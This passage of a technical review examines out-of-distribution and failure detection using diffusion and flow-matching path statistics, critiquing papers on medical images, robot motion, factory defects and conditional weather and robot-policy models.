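The likelihood of Glow, the invertible network from the early likelihood tests, averaged 0.563 and 0.354 on the same tasks, so it usually ranked far outliers as more normal than inliers. The strongest competing method, an energy-based model trained with extra synthetic outliers, has results for only the first four datasets. On those, it averages 0.798 and 0.979, about the same as the path detector's 0.809 and 0.978, but the path detector needs no synthetic outliers.

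The near-OOD results are the best evidence so far that path statistics can respond to content. Inliers and outliers come from the same dataset, so differences in resizing or file format should matter much less than between CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Some of these differences may remain, because the healthy and sick patients in chest X-ray collections often come from different hospitals. Tissue types can also differ in how much fine detail they contain. The results don't show that the path's bending matters, because this detector's curvature term reduces to the difference between the first and last noise predictions.

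The far-OOD result for COVID-19 is surprisingly poor, with an average of 0.707 over five outlier datasets. The average would be 0.8 even if the detector had separated four of them perfectly and ranked the fifth completely backwards, so it had trouble with at least two. Only one of the five is another set of chest X-rays, so at least one of the datasets it had trouble with contains other kinds of images.

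The choice of base model matters much more here than it did for photographs. The paper compares near-OOD results on two datasets:

| Base model trained on | Inliers: blood cells | Inliers: chest X-rays (pneumonia) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| Blood cells | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| Colon tissue | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Several medical datasets pooled | 0.775 | 0.597 |

The ImageNet model is close to chance, so refitting the density does not make up for a base model from the wrong domain. Pooling medical datasets also hurt. The paper suggests that mixing them flattens the differences in curvature between paths, but doesn't test this. (The 0.868 may come from the kidney-tissue model, since the paper's text assigns greyscale images such as X-rays to that one.)

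A hospital with few images may do better with a model trained on a different, larger dataset than with one trained on its own. On blood cells, models trained on fewer than about 10,000 healthy images did worse than the model trained on about 90,000 images of colon tissue. Training a separate model for each dataset raised the far-OOD average from 0.937 to 0.983 but lowered the near-OOD average from 0.833 to 0.778.

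The detector uses five function evaluations and takes 55 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. A detector that reconstructs the image uses 100 evaluations and takes 940 milliseconds.

### Robot and vehicle motion

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DOSE3*, apply DiffPath's sums to sequences of poses. A pose is an object's position together with its orientation. Positions can be noised like pixels, but orientations can't, because adding two rotation matrices does not generally give a rotation. DOSE3 therefore converts each rotation $R$ to a vector, $\log R$, whose direction gives the axis and whose length gives the angle. Shrinking a rotation by a factor $k$ means shrinking that vector and converting back:

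$$k\otimes R=\exp(k\log R).$$

With $k=0.5$, a 90-degree rotation becomes a 45-degree rotation about the same axis. To add noise, DOSE3 draws a random vector, converts it to a rotation and applies that rotation after the scaled-down one.

The detector computes DiffPath's six sums separately for position and for each of the three rotation axes, which gives 24 numbers per sequence. It scores these numbers with a Gaussian mixture or kernel density estimate fitted to the inliers. DOSE3 adds random noise to each sequence instead of following the deterministic equation, so it tests DiffPath's statistics but not the path along which DiffPath computes them.

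The data are sequences of 128 poses from the car-journey datasets Oxford RobotCar and KITTI and the object-tracking dataset IROS20. The table gives AUROCs, with the inliers named first.

| Training data and statistics | Oxford vs KITTI | KITTI vs Oxford | Oxford vs IROS20 | IROS20 vs Oxford | KITTI vs IROS20 | IROS20 vs KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, positions only | 0.362 | 0.770 | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.793 | 0.409 |
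| KITTI, rotation axes combined | 0.845 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.398 | 1.000 | 0.234 |
| KITTI, all 24 numbers | 1.000 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.897 |
| Oxford, all 24 numbers | 0.934 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 1.000 | 0.433 |

With the KITTI model, nearly all the signal comes from rotation, and the detector works well only if it keeps the three axes separate. As with photographs, the number of noise levels hardly matters. The average AUROC is 0.964 with five levels and 0.966 with thirty.

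With the Oxford model, the detector ranks most Oxford journeys as more normal than the IROS20 sequences it was fitted to accept. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of Oxford's journeys. The same reversal could occur when the inliers vary widely and the outliers vary little, if the outliers' statistics fall near the middle of the inliers' range.

The rotation signal may come from the datasets' coordinate conventions rather than from how the cars moved. The two datasets' noise predictions differ most clearly for rotation about the z-axis, which points forward from the camera in KITTI's standard coordinates but down through the car in Oxford's. A car that turns a corner therefore rotates about a different axis in each dataset. Cheng and colleagues describe centring and scaling the positions, but not converting the orientations to common axes. Without that conversion,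 the detector could separate the datasets by their conventions alone. Repeating the test with both datasets on the same axes would settle this.

The comparison with other methods is also weak. Both baselines, an energy-based model and a Glow likelihood ratio, were trained only on KITTI. The energy-based model's AUROC is 0.211 for Oxford vs KITTI and 0.786 for KITTI vs Oxford. These add up to almost 1, so the model appears to rank the sequences in the same order whichever dataset supplies the inliers, as the untrained network did with photographs. DOSE3 refits its density for every task, so its advantage may come largely from the refitting.

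### Simulated robots

Barkley and colleagues tested SCOPED on recorded steps from reinforcement learning simulations, where behaviour can change while the simulated robot stays the same. Each step contains the agent's observation, its action, the next observation and the reward. They used a single noise level and trained a diffusion model on each dataset.

On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, SCOPED separated every tested pair of datasets perfectly. Some pairs came from tasks with different goals, such as a humanoid standing and a humanoid walking. In the humanoid example, the ratio of score-function size to curvature clustered near 1 for inliers, as the theory predicts for a model applied to its own data.

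Perfect separation isn't always desirable. The tested shifts include agents trained for the same task from different random seeds, which may be equally good at it. An operator who regards any competent performance as normal would get constant false alarms from a detector that separates them. The separation may also be easier than it looks. In the humanoid example, each agent's action was a fixed function of what it observed, so even a small difference in behaviour could put another agent's data outside the inliers' narrow range.

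The D4RL collection is harder. For each simulated robot, it has recordings from an untrained agent ("random"), a partly trained one ("medium") and a fully trained one ("expert"). A fourth set, "medium-replay", contains everything the medium agent did during its training. SCOPED is nearly perfect on most pairs for two of the three robots tested, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. SCOPED does worse on the third, a four-legged robot, especially at telling medium data from expert or medium-replay data.

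Training on medium-replay, the most varied set, did not give the best detector for the hopper or the walker, and helped only in some cases with the four-legged robot. Barkley and colleagues argue that replay data are noisy and inconsistent, while expert data cover many situations coherently. But their results pair each training set with an outlier set, so the training data also seem to define what is normal. If so, a detector trained on a broader set also accepts a broader range of behaviour, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of the base model's diversity.

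Javid and colleagues applied DUO to the same collection, using ready-made models called Diffusers, which plan a robot's movements by generating whole trajectories. They scored short windows of movement, and replaced the rotated images that DUO uses for tuning with trajectories that were reversed, shuffled or perturbed with noise. Random behaviour was easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. The results for medium and medium-replay data depend heavily on which one supplies the inliers:

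| Robot | Medium vs medium-replay | Medium-replay vs medium |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.869 | 0.513 |
| Hopper | 0.991 | 0.579 |
| Walker2d | 0.940 | 0.516 |

Javid and colleagues attribute the low figures to the resemblance between medium behaviour and part of the replay data, but actual overlap can't be the whole reason. If a fraction $f$ of the replay windows followed exactly the same distribution as the medium windows, no detector could exceed an AUROC of $1-f/2$ in the first column. The hopper's 0.991 therefore limits $f$ to about 2%. The two kinds of behaviour are almost completely separable, yet a detector fitted to the broad replay data still scores medium behaviour as normal. DiffPath showed a milder version of this asymmetry after matched resizing, when it could detect CIFAR-10 photographs among CelebA faces but not the reverse.

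### Flow matching and factory defects

Flow-matching models raise a separate problem for path statistics. People often describe these models' paths as nearly straight, and a straight path at constant speed has no acceleration to measure.

An ordinary flow-matching model does not have this property. Take the one-dimensional example from earlier, with data of mean 0 and variance 4, and let $t$ run from 0 at the data to 1 at the noise. The input 5 follows

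$$x_t=\frac52\sqrt{4(1-t)^2+t^2}.$$

The input starts at 5, falls to about 2.24 at $t=0.8$, and then rises to 2.5. Its acceleration is proportional to the size of the input, so the acceleration still carries information. If further training straightened the path, the input would move from 5 to 2.5 at a constant speed of 2.5. The acceleration would be zero, but the speed would still depend on the input. Perfect diffusion and flow-matching models make the same noise predictions at the same noise-to-signal ratio, so DiffPath's statistics would be the same for both.

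Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, tested a velocity-based detector on photographs of manufactured goods, where the outliers have defects such as scratches. It does not follow the model's own path. It draws a straight line from random noise $\epsilon$ to the test image $y$, and compares the network's velocity at points along the line with the line's own velocity, $y-\epsilon$. Here $t$ runs the other way, from noise to image, so the points are $x_t=(1-t)\epsilon+ty$. Multiplying the squared difference by $t^2$ turns it into an error in predicting the noise:

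$$t^2\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(y-\epsilon)\rVert^2=\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert^2,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The Flow Mismatching score is the model's training loss on the test image, reweighted by $t^2$. It is therefore a form of denoising error, and its results don't show whether the speed or curvature of a learned flow path can reveal outliers.

The detector repeats the comparison for ten noise samples at ten time points each, for 100 function evaluations in total. For every pixel and time point, it keeps the smallest of the ten errors, so a large error from one noise sample can't flag the image by itself. The image's score is the highest value in the resulting error map plus the average of the top 1% of values.

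Like Javid and colleagues, Chen and colleagues show that the average error is the sum of the difficulty of denoising the test images and a mismatch term that is never negative. They attribute the detector's success to the mismatch. But the difficulty also changes with the test images, so a defect that makes a rough surface smoother could in principle lower the error. Scoring by the pixels with the largest errors reduces the risk of missing such a defect, because the defect needs to raise the error in only one place.

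MVTec-AD, a standard collection for this purpose, has 15 categories of objects and surfaces. Chen and colleagues also tested other detectors based on flow matching, most of them with the same type of network:

| Detector | Approach | AUROC for whole images |
|---|---|---|
| TCCM | Measures the error of a single velocity prediction | 0.639 |
| D-Flow | Searches for the closest image the model can generate | 0.753 |
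| Reflect | Moves the image towards normal data and measures the change | 0.756 |
| WT-Flow, on pixels | Moves data towards noise to estimate density | 0.917 |
| WT-Flow, on a pretrained network's features | As above | 0.952 |
| ReconFlow | Reconstructs the image | 0.966 |
| Flow Mismatching | Compares velocities along straight lines | 0.987 |

TCCM's low score should carry little weight because the method was designed for tabular data, not images. On VisA, a second dataset with 12 categories, Flow Mismatching scored 0.980. It also locates defects well on MVTec-AD, with a pixel-level average precision of 0.675, compared with 0.561 for the best of ten established detectors.

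These results are for a model that receives the product category as an input. Chen and colleagues also trained a model without that input on all categories together. They report that it still locates defects well on both MVTec-AD and VisA. They also report that it detects defective images well on VisA, but they don't claim this for MVTec-AD.

Their review includes one detector closer to DiffPath's first statistic. It uses simplified measures of the velocity's size to find unusual particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, where decisions must be made in real time. Chen and colleagues did not include the detector in their comparison.

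### Telling kinds of shift apart

A hospital can't tell from a single detection score whether an unusual scan shows a new disease or came from a new scanner. DISC, the method in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is meant to identify the kind of shift from many comparisons between noised images and the network's reconstructions. Besides pixel error and perceptual similarity, it measures structural similarity, texture and frequency content, and how stable the network's internal features are when the input changes slightly.

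The test used five kinds of outlier for each inlier dataset. For CIFAR-10, these were mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, images altered to fool a classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. The paper reports how accurately the kinds could be told apart by clustering the measurements without labels and, separately, by training a small network on labelled examples.

| Measurements | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, labelled | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, labelled |
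|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error of a diffusion model | 0.397 | 0.382 | 0.328 | 0.391 |
| All baseline scores combined | 0.491 | 0.708 | 0.234 | 0.337 |
| DISC | 0.512 | 0.713 | 0.478 | 0.620 |

DISC clearly outperforms pixel error alone. On CIFAR-10, combining the outputs of existing detectors works about as well as DISC, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, DISC performs much better, but it still mislabels more than a third of the images.

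The test treats each dataset or alteration as its own kind of shift. A network trained on labelled examples to recognise butterflies has not learned to recognise new classes in general, and might not put an unfamiliar animal in the same group as the butterflies. The labelled version also needs examples of the outliers, which an unsupervised detector does not have.

The extra measurements matter less for ordinary detection. On CIFAR-10, DISC's average AUROC is 0.826, slightly below the 0.842 of a detector based on distances between a classifier's features. On tabular data, DISC also checks whether the reconstruction preserves the order of the values, which raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.86.

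### How much refitting the statistics need

In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how few inliers a detector like DiffPath needs when its user changes the definition of normal. Like Heng and colleagues, they used a model trained on CelebA, and they used the same twelve pairs of small-image datasets. Their method, UFCOD, computes a "path energy" and a "dynamics energy" for each image. These are the squares of DiffPath's two original sums, except that the noise predictions come from randomly noised copies of the image.

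As the paper describes it, UFCOD draws new noise at every level, which changes what dynamics energy measures. Let $m_t$ be the average noise prediction for a given image at level $t$. The expected squared change between two levels is then

$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\epsilon_{t+1}-\hat\epsilon_t\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert\hat\epsilon_{t+1}\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert\hat\epsilon_t\rVert^2-2\,m_{t+1}\!\cdot m_t .$$

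Path energy already includes the first two terms. When the noise is strong, most of the change comes from the new noise and carries little information about the image. Dynamics energy is therefore a poor measure of how smoothly the predictions change, although Li, Qin and colleagues interpret it as one.

UFCOD compares a new image's two numbers with those of 80 to 150 inliers, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Its average AUROC is 0.937, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath fitted to the full training sets. It has the same weakness on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where it scores 0.547. Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its main table. For CIFAR-10 vs Textures, the AUROC is 0.954 in the text and 0.883 in the table.

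The method needs more inliers than the reference images it uses, because it picks those images to represent a larger collection. In an early version of the method, picking them at random instead lowered the average over the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tasks only slightly, from 0.878 to 0.868. About a hundred inliers therefore seem to be enough to refit a two-number detector, at least for these datasets.

No amount of refitting made the ImageNet model work on blood cells and X-rays. A user in a new field will therefore probably need a base model from that field, and then a modest number of inliers for each new task.

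The main doubt is still whether the scores reflect differences in content or in how the data were recorded. In the tests by Javid and colleagues with human faces as inliers, DiffPath scored 0.998 against microscope images but did little better than chance against animal faces. Microscope images differ from portraits in both content and equipment, while the animal faces are also photographs. The medical near-OOD results show that the statistics can do better when the outliers come from the same dataset. None of the medical tests used healthy scans from a second scanner as outliers, which would show how often a change of equipment alone causes a scan to be flagged.

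## Do path statistics work when the model is conditional?

Most of the detectors described so far use unconditional models. Weather forecasters and robot policies are conditional. They generate a forecast or a movement to match a condition, such as a weather map or a camera image. Their users need a warning when the condition is unlike anything in training, because the model will return a plausible answer anyway. Tsakonas and colleagues give the example of the weather model FourCastNet. When trained on data without strong tropical cyclones, it forecast mild conditions as a Category 5 storm approached.

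### Three questions about an output and its condition

Suppose the condition $c$ is today's temperature map and $x$ is the map six hours later. A detector could answer any of three questions:

- Is $x$ unusual, meaning unlike other temperature maps?
- Is $c$ unusual?
- Do $x$ and $c$ fail to match, as when a January map precedes a July one by six hours?

The joint density of a pair is $p(x,c)=p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$. A conditional model learns only the first factor, so it is suited to judging whether $x$ matches $c$. Estimating how common $x$ is overall also requires $p(c)$.

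*Beyond Penalization* (2026), which concerns robots and other agents that learn from recorded data, uses separate diffusion models for two of these questions. One model receives the state and denoises the action, so its error measures how well the action fits the state. The other denoises the state alone, so its error measures how familiar the state is.

There are also two ways to obtain a path from a conditional model. If $x$ already exists, a detector can invert it under $c$, following it to noise as DiffPath does. The path then depends on both $x$ and $c$. A forecaster has no $x$ yet, so its detector has to generate an output from random noise under $c$ and use the path of that generation. This path depends only on $c$ and the starting noise, so it cannot show whether an observed $x$ is abnormal.

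### What a perfect conditional model can reveal

At each state $x_t$ and condition $c$, a perfect flow model returns the average velocity of the training lines that pass through $x_t$ under that condition. Rare conditions contribute less to the total loss, but the best velocity for them is the same. Two perfect weather models, one trained on 1% winter maps and the other on 50%, would therefore be identical.

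A perfect model of $p(x\mid c)$ therefore contains no information about $p(c)$. If a condition never occurred in training, the loss does not constrain the output for it, so the path depends on how the network extrapolates.

A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let $x$ given $c$ follow $N(wc,s^2)$, and let $t$ run from 0 at the data to 1 at the noise. Under condition $c$, the noised outputs have mean $(1-t)wc$ and standard deviation $q_t=\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}$. Each path stays the same number $z$ of standard deviations from the mean:

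$$x_t=(1-t)wc+q_t z .$$

Generation starts from the noise $z$ and ends at $wc+sz$. The straight line between these endpoints is $(1-t)(wc+sz)+tz$, and subtracting it from the path gives

$$\text{deviation}=\big[q_t-(1-t)s-t\big]\,z .$$

The condition has cancelled. It remains in the average velocity from noise to data, which is $wc+(s-1)z$. With $w=2$ and $s=0.5$, the values are:

| Procedure | Condition $c$ | Noise $z$ | Output $x$ | Deviation at $t=0.5$ | Average velocity |
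|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the noise 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.19 | 1.5 |
| Sample from the noise 1 | 10 | 1 | 20.5 | −0.19 | 19.5 |
| Invert the output 2.5 | 10 | −35 | 2.5 | 6.68 | 37.5 |

Inverting 2.5 under the wrong condition produces an extreme path, so inversion detects the mismatch. But sampling under $c=10$ produces the same bend as sampling under $c=1$, even if no training condition was near 10. The noise predictions along the sampled path are $tz/q_t$, which also do not depend on $c$, so DiffPath's sums would be the same for both conditions.

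Average velocity does differ with the value of $c$, but a statistical scorer would be needed to tell whether that value is rare. If the valid conditions lay between −2 and 2, a density fitted to their average velocities would flag 19.5, the average velocity for $c=10$. This works only if the network continues the linear trend outside that range. If the network treated every condition above 2 as 2, the average velocity for $c=10$ would be 3.5 and the scorer would accept it.

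The average velocity also equals the output minus the starting noise, so it gives a detector no information from the path that isn't already in the output.

### Straightness scores on ordinary conditional flows

Tsakonas and colleagues tested whether the straightness of a sampled path reveals an unfamiliar condition. Their score, DOT (divergence from optimal trajectory), compares the path with the straight line from its starting noise $\epsilon$ to its own endpoint $\hat x$:

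$$S_{\mathrm{DOT}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1D\,\Big\lVert x_{t_i}-\big[(1-t_i)\hat x+t_i\epsilon\big]\Big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute differences. A larger score means a more abnormal condition. The model has to generate the path anyway, so computing the score adds only about 0.8% to the running time.

The tests used three kinds of data. In the spiral tasks, valid conditions were points on a two-dimensional spiral, and invalid conditions were points off it. The model had to predict the next ten points along the spiral in one task, and generate any point on the spiral except the given one in the other.

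In the weather task, the model received a 64×64 map of surface temperature and forecast the map for six hours later. The invalid input maps had artificial hotspots in historically cold regions. In the digit task, the model turned greyscale handwritten digits into colour house numbers, and the invalid conditions were pictures of clothing or handwritten Japanese characters.

The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary flow models and for the same score after the special training described below. The ensemble score measures how much three separately trained models disagree.

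| Task and invalid conditions | Likelihood | Straightness | Ensemble | Straightness after special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, generate a point | 0.493 | 0.495 | – | 0.981 |
| Spiral, predict ten points | 0.566 | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Weather, hotspots | 0.512 | 0.599 | 0.863 | 0.991 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.529 | 0.527 | – | 0.955 |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 0.516 | 0.513 | – | 0.860 |

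Straightness performs at or near chance on ordinary models. Likelihood does no better, which makes sense because it is computed on the model's own output. In the Gaussian example, the log-likelihood of a sampled output depends on $z$ and $s$ but not on $c$.

The result on the spiral generation task was almost inevitable. The task's valid outputs are almost the same for every condition, so a perfect model would practically ignore $c$, and no statistic of its paths could reveal an invalid condition. The weather task is more informative. An ensemble detects the hotspots fairly well, so separately trained networks extrapolate to them differently, but a single network's path is almost as straight as usual.

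#### The smoothness argument

Tsakonas and colleagues explain these results by the smoothness of neural networks. They define the transport energy $\mathcal E(c)$ as the mean squared difference between the network's velocity and a straight-line velocity $u$. Suppose the network's velocity changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the condition, and its length never exceeds $M$. They prove that for a valid condition $c$ and an invalid one $\tilde c$,

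$$|\mathcal E(\tilde c)-\mathcal E(c)|\le 2K\,(M+\lVert u\rVert)\,\lVert\tilde c-c\rVert .$$

Training makes the energy small for valid conditions. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, which keeps $K$ small, so the energy should also stay small for invalid conditions nearby. The model then follows an efficient path to a plausible output, and the energy doesn't reveal that the condition was invalid.

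The inequality is correct, but it does not prove that ordinary models must fail. It limits the change in energy only near valid conditions, and the limit grows with distance from them. The bound can also be loose. A 64×64 map has 4,096 values, so the noise alone gives $u$ a length of about 64. The bound then allows the energy to change at more than 100 times the rate $K$. Tsakonas and colleagues do not measure $K$ for their networks.

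Valid conditions do not generally have energy close to zero either, because the network can learn only an average velocity when $c$ leaves $x$ uncertain. The paper gives the same explanation for why valid paths bend.

The argument also applies only to straightness. In the Gaussian example, the network changes smoothly with $c$ and the straightness stays constant, but the average velocity still changes. A smooth network can therefore give invalid conditions unusual values of other statistics.

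### Training the model to bend its paths

The remedy proposed by Tsakonas and colleagues, Diverging Flows, changes how the model learns. For every valid condition, training also constructs an invalid condition $\tilde c$ and penalises the network if it predicts a good velocity under it. Write $e(c)$ for the length of the difference between the network's velocity and the correct one. The penalty is

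$$L_{\text{repel}}=\max\big(0,\;e(c)-e(\tilde c)+m_r\big),$$

where $m_r$ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1 and errors of 0.2 under $c$ and 0.5 under $\tilde c$, the penalty is 0.7. It disappears once the error under $\tilde c$ reaches 1.2, so the network has no reason to make the velocity ever more extreme. A similar penalty applies to the angle between the two velocities. Training adds both penalties to the ordinary flow-matching loss.

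An adversarial search generates the invalid conditions. It starts from a valid condition and changes it, within a small fixed limit, to increase the flow-matching error as much as possible. As the penalties make the model more sensitive near the boundary of the valid conditions, the search finds harder examples there.

Tsakonas and colleagues prove that a path must bend if its velocity varies. If the mean squared difference between the velocity and the path's own average velocity is at least $\Delta$, the total squared acceleration is at least $\pi^2\Delta$. But the training penalty compares velocities with the correct velocity for the *valid* pair. A network could satisfy it by moving in a straight line at constant speed to the wrong place, which would give a large error and no bend. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the paths bend, although they do in experiments.

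The experiments strongly support it. The AUROCs rise to between 0.860 and 0.998 with almost no loss of quality, and the mean squared error of the weather forecasts rises only from $8.1\times10^{-4}$ to $8.2\times10^{-4}$. With a threshold calibrated to reject 5% of valid maps, the detector accepts only 1.6% of the maps with hotspots. The weather model also perfectly separates images of digits, clothing and pure noise from temperature maps, although training had used only small changes to real maps.

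The method depends on good invalid examples. On the spiral prediction task, replacing the adversarial search with random points lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.662. For digits, distorting and shearing the conditions worked slightly better than the adversarial search, but for weather this gave an AUROC of only 0.733. The settings also affect detection. In the weather tests, different margins, weights and search limits gave AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.992, while forecast quality barely changed, so a user without examples of invalid maps would have trouble telling that a setting was bad.

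### The comparison with DiffPath

An appendix to the same paper compares Diverging Flows with DiffPath:

| Task and invalid conditions | Diverging Flows, adversarial search | Diverging Flows, image distortions | DiffPath-1D | DiffPath-6D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, hotspots | 0.991 | 0.733 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.955 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 0.860 | 0.892 | 0.863 | 0.929 |

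DiffPath-6D has the highest score in every row, but this doesn't show that path statistics work on conditional models. Tsakonas and colleagues did not run DiffPath on the conditional flow models. They trained separate diffusion models for it from scratch, on what they call "our exact in-distribution data".

They do not state whether these models were conditional or whether "data" means the conditions, the outputs or both. Each was probably an unconditional model of the conditions, such as handwritten digits, because they describe DiffPath as a method for unconditional models that needs a second model alongside the predictor, and the images it scored were conditions. If so, the diffusion model learned $p(c)$, the factor that a conditional model lacks, and the test was an ordinary comparison of digits with clothing.

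An ordinary unconditional detector can apparently check the conditions without invented invalid examples or retraining the forecaster, but it requires a second network and extra passes. Diverging Flows avoids both by keeping everything in one model.

The comparison gives little evidence about why straightness failed on the ordinary flow models, because DiffPath-6D differed from that test in four ways. It used a different model, inverted a given image instead of sampling a new one, used six numbers instead of one, and scored them with a fitted density instead of flagging only large values. Tsakonas and colleagues attribute the difference to flow matching, whose paths they regard as too straight for DiffPath. But as explained earlier, ordinary flow paths bend, and perfect flow and diffusion models make the same noise predictions.

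### What the bend responds to

The bend in the Gaussian example depends on the spread $s$ of the outputs, but not on $c$ itself. For $z=1$, the size of the deviation at $t=0.5$ is 0 when $s=0$, 0.19 when $s=0.5$, and 0.29 when $s=1$. *AdaFlow* (2024) uses the limiting case, $s=0$, in robot policies. If only one action is possible in a given state, the path is straight and the model can generate the action in a single step.

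*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a measure of uncertainty for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of actions. The paper writes the velocity as the vector from the current state to the average of the endpoints still possible under the model, divided by the time remaining. A path bends only when that average moves, so the path is straight if the endpoint is certain from the beginning.

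Their statistic, accel, adds up the changes in velocity between steps and divides by the average speed. Like DOT, it uses a path the policy already generates. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its rank correlation with the spread of many action sequences sampled from the same observation ranged from 0.381 to 0.826. Stopping the sum before the last steps usually raised the correlation, though the reported best stopping points are the ones that gave the highest correlation.

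Stopping early has a mathematical justification. Rao and colleagues argue that accel should grow from zero in proportion to the variance of the outputs, but their proof excludes the end of the path. In the Gaussian example, the total change in velocity over the whole path is $(1+s)|z|$ for any positive spread $s$. This total approaches $|z|$ as $s$ shrinks, but it is zero when $s$ is exactly zero. Most of the change occurs just before the data end and depends very little on $s$.

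Dividing by speed also makes unfamiliar conditions harder to detect. In the table above, sampling under $c=1$ and $c=10$ gives the same total change in velocity, 1.5, but the average speeds are 1.5 and 19.5, so accel is 1.0 for $c=1$ and 0.08 for $c=10$. A detector that treats high values as a sign of unfamiliar conditions would therefore rate $c=10$, which is far outside the training range, as much more familiar than the ordinary $c=1$.

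Rao and colleagues illustrate unfamiliar conditions with a small two-dimensional model. Under a condition left out of training, its paths curve sharply and end far apart. However, the figure shows only the condition with the largest curvature out of three that were left out. Tsakonas and colleagues made no such selection in their tests and found that straightness performed close to chance, so their results are better evidence of how an ordinary network behaves.

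Changing the starting noise also changes how much the paths bend. *WarmPrior* (2026) replaced standard Gaussian noise with a starting distribution based on a temporal prior, which straightened the paths of robot policies for the same observations. A threshold calibrated for one starting distribution would not carry over to another.

#### Uncertainty and legitimate choice

The spread can be large even when nothing is wrong. If −1 and 1 are two equally good actions, their variance is 1, and the path has to bend toward one of them.

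Measuring the posterior covariance late on the path removes most of this effect, because by then the state is close to either −1 or 1 and nearly determines the endpoint. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, calculate this covariance from the derivative of a trained policy's velocity, nine tenths of the way from noise to action. They use it to decide how many planned actions the robot should carry out before it observes again and replans.

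One of their tasks was to put two coffee pots on a stove. The robot could start with either pot, so the sampled plans varied a lot, but the covariance around each plan rose only modestly. Their method made 14.7% fewer decisions on this task than a method based on the variety of sampled plans, and both had a 75% success rate. On tasks with shifted positions, their method succeeded in 49.2% of attempts, compared with 48.7% for the variety-based method and 47.2% for a fixed planning interval. The extra calculation tripled the time per plan from 68 to 204 milliseconds, while the variety-based method took 583 milliseconds.

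Even so, the posterior covariance is not a detector of unfamiliar conditions. In the Gaussian example, it depends on $s$ and the noise level but not on $c$.

### Detecting failures in robot policies

Robotics researchers often try to detect whether a policy will fail at its task, rather than whether its observation is out of distribution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines detection this way and notes that existing OOD methods are hard to apply directly to diffusion policies because these policies use many denoising steps. Statistics from a path the policy has already computed avoid this problem.

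Rao and colleagues tested accel on four policies and two sets of simulated household tasks. Their monitor kept a running total of how far accel exceeded its normal level, so brief peaks faded and it took a persistent rise to set off an alarm. They set the alarm threshold using 50 successful attempts, aiming for false alarms in 10% of successes. The table gives the share of failed attempts detected, averaged over the eight combinations of policy and task set.

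| Detector | What it needs | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | A classifier trained on successes and failures | 0.68 |
| accel | One generated path | 0.66 |
| Straightness | One generated path | 0.65 |
| STAC | 32 sampled plans per decision | 0.60 |
| RND-OE | A network trained on observations from successes | 0.40 |

The two path statistics perform nearly as well as the best trained detector and require almost no extra computation. In one attempt, the robot dropped a pitcher, accel rose sharply, and the alarm went off a few decisions later. The share that accel detected ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the policy and tasks.

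Neither statistic detects confident mistakes. One policy misinterpreted its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, and accel stayed low throughout. An unfamiliar condition can cause this kind of error when a network extrapolates smoothly. The benchmark also includes many kinds of failure, on both familiar and unfamiliar observations, so 0.66 does not estimate how well accel detects off-support conditions.

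#### Averaging likelihoods over sampled motions

The recovery system in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* does ask about the robot's state. To estimate the likelihood of each motion sampled from the current state, it adds noise at three levels and measures how well the model restores the motion. If restoration is poor on average, the robot tries to recover before continuing. (As printed, the score is an average of divergences that grow with restoration error, but the system flags low values, so a minus sign appears to be missing.)

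For a perfect conditional model, this average would measure only how much the motions from a state vary. In the Gaussian example, the expected squared denoising error at noise-to-signal ratio $\gamma$ is $s^2\gamma^2/(s^2+\gamma^2)$ for every condition $c$. With $s=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, this error is 0.2 whether the condition is common or has never occurred.

The robot's model may contain more information than that. Its trajectories include states as well as movements, and it can generate them without a given starting state, so it has learned a joint distribution, which depends on how common each state is. The whole system improved task performance by 96% on a real robot hand turning a screwdriver. That figure covers detection and recovery together, so it does not measure the detector's accuracy.

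*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) found that diffusion-based detection had low accuracy. The network's noise predictions almost exactly followed a standard normal distribution, whether or not the inputs had been disturbed with Gaussian noise. The paper acknowledges that this comparison pools the predictions, so it could miss differences between individual inputs. Gaussian disturbances are also especially hard to detect because they look like the noise the network has learned to remove.

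### Guidance and memorised prompts

Text-to-image models usually strengthen the influence of the prompt through classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise once with the condition and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{guided}}=\hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+g\,\big[\hat\epsilon(x_t,c)-\hat\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no condition and $g$ is the guidance scale. With $g=1$, the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction.

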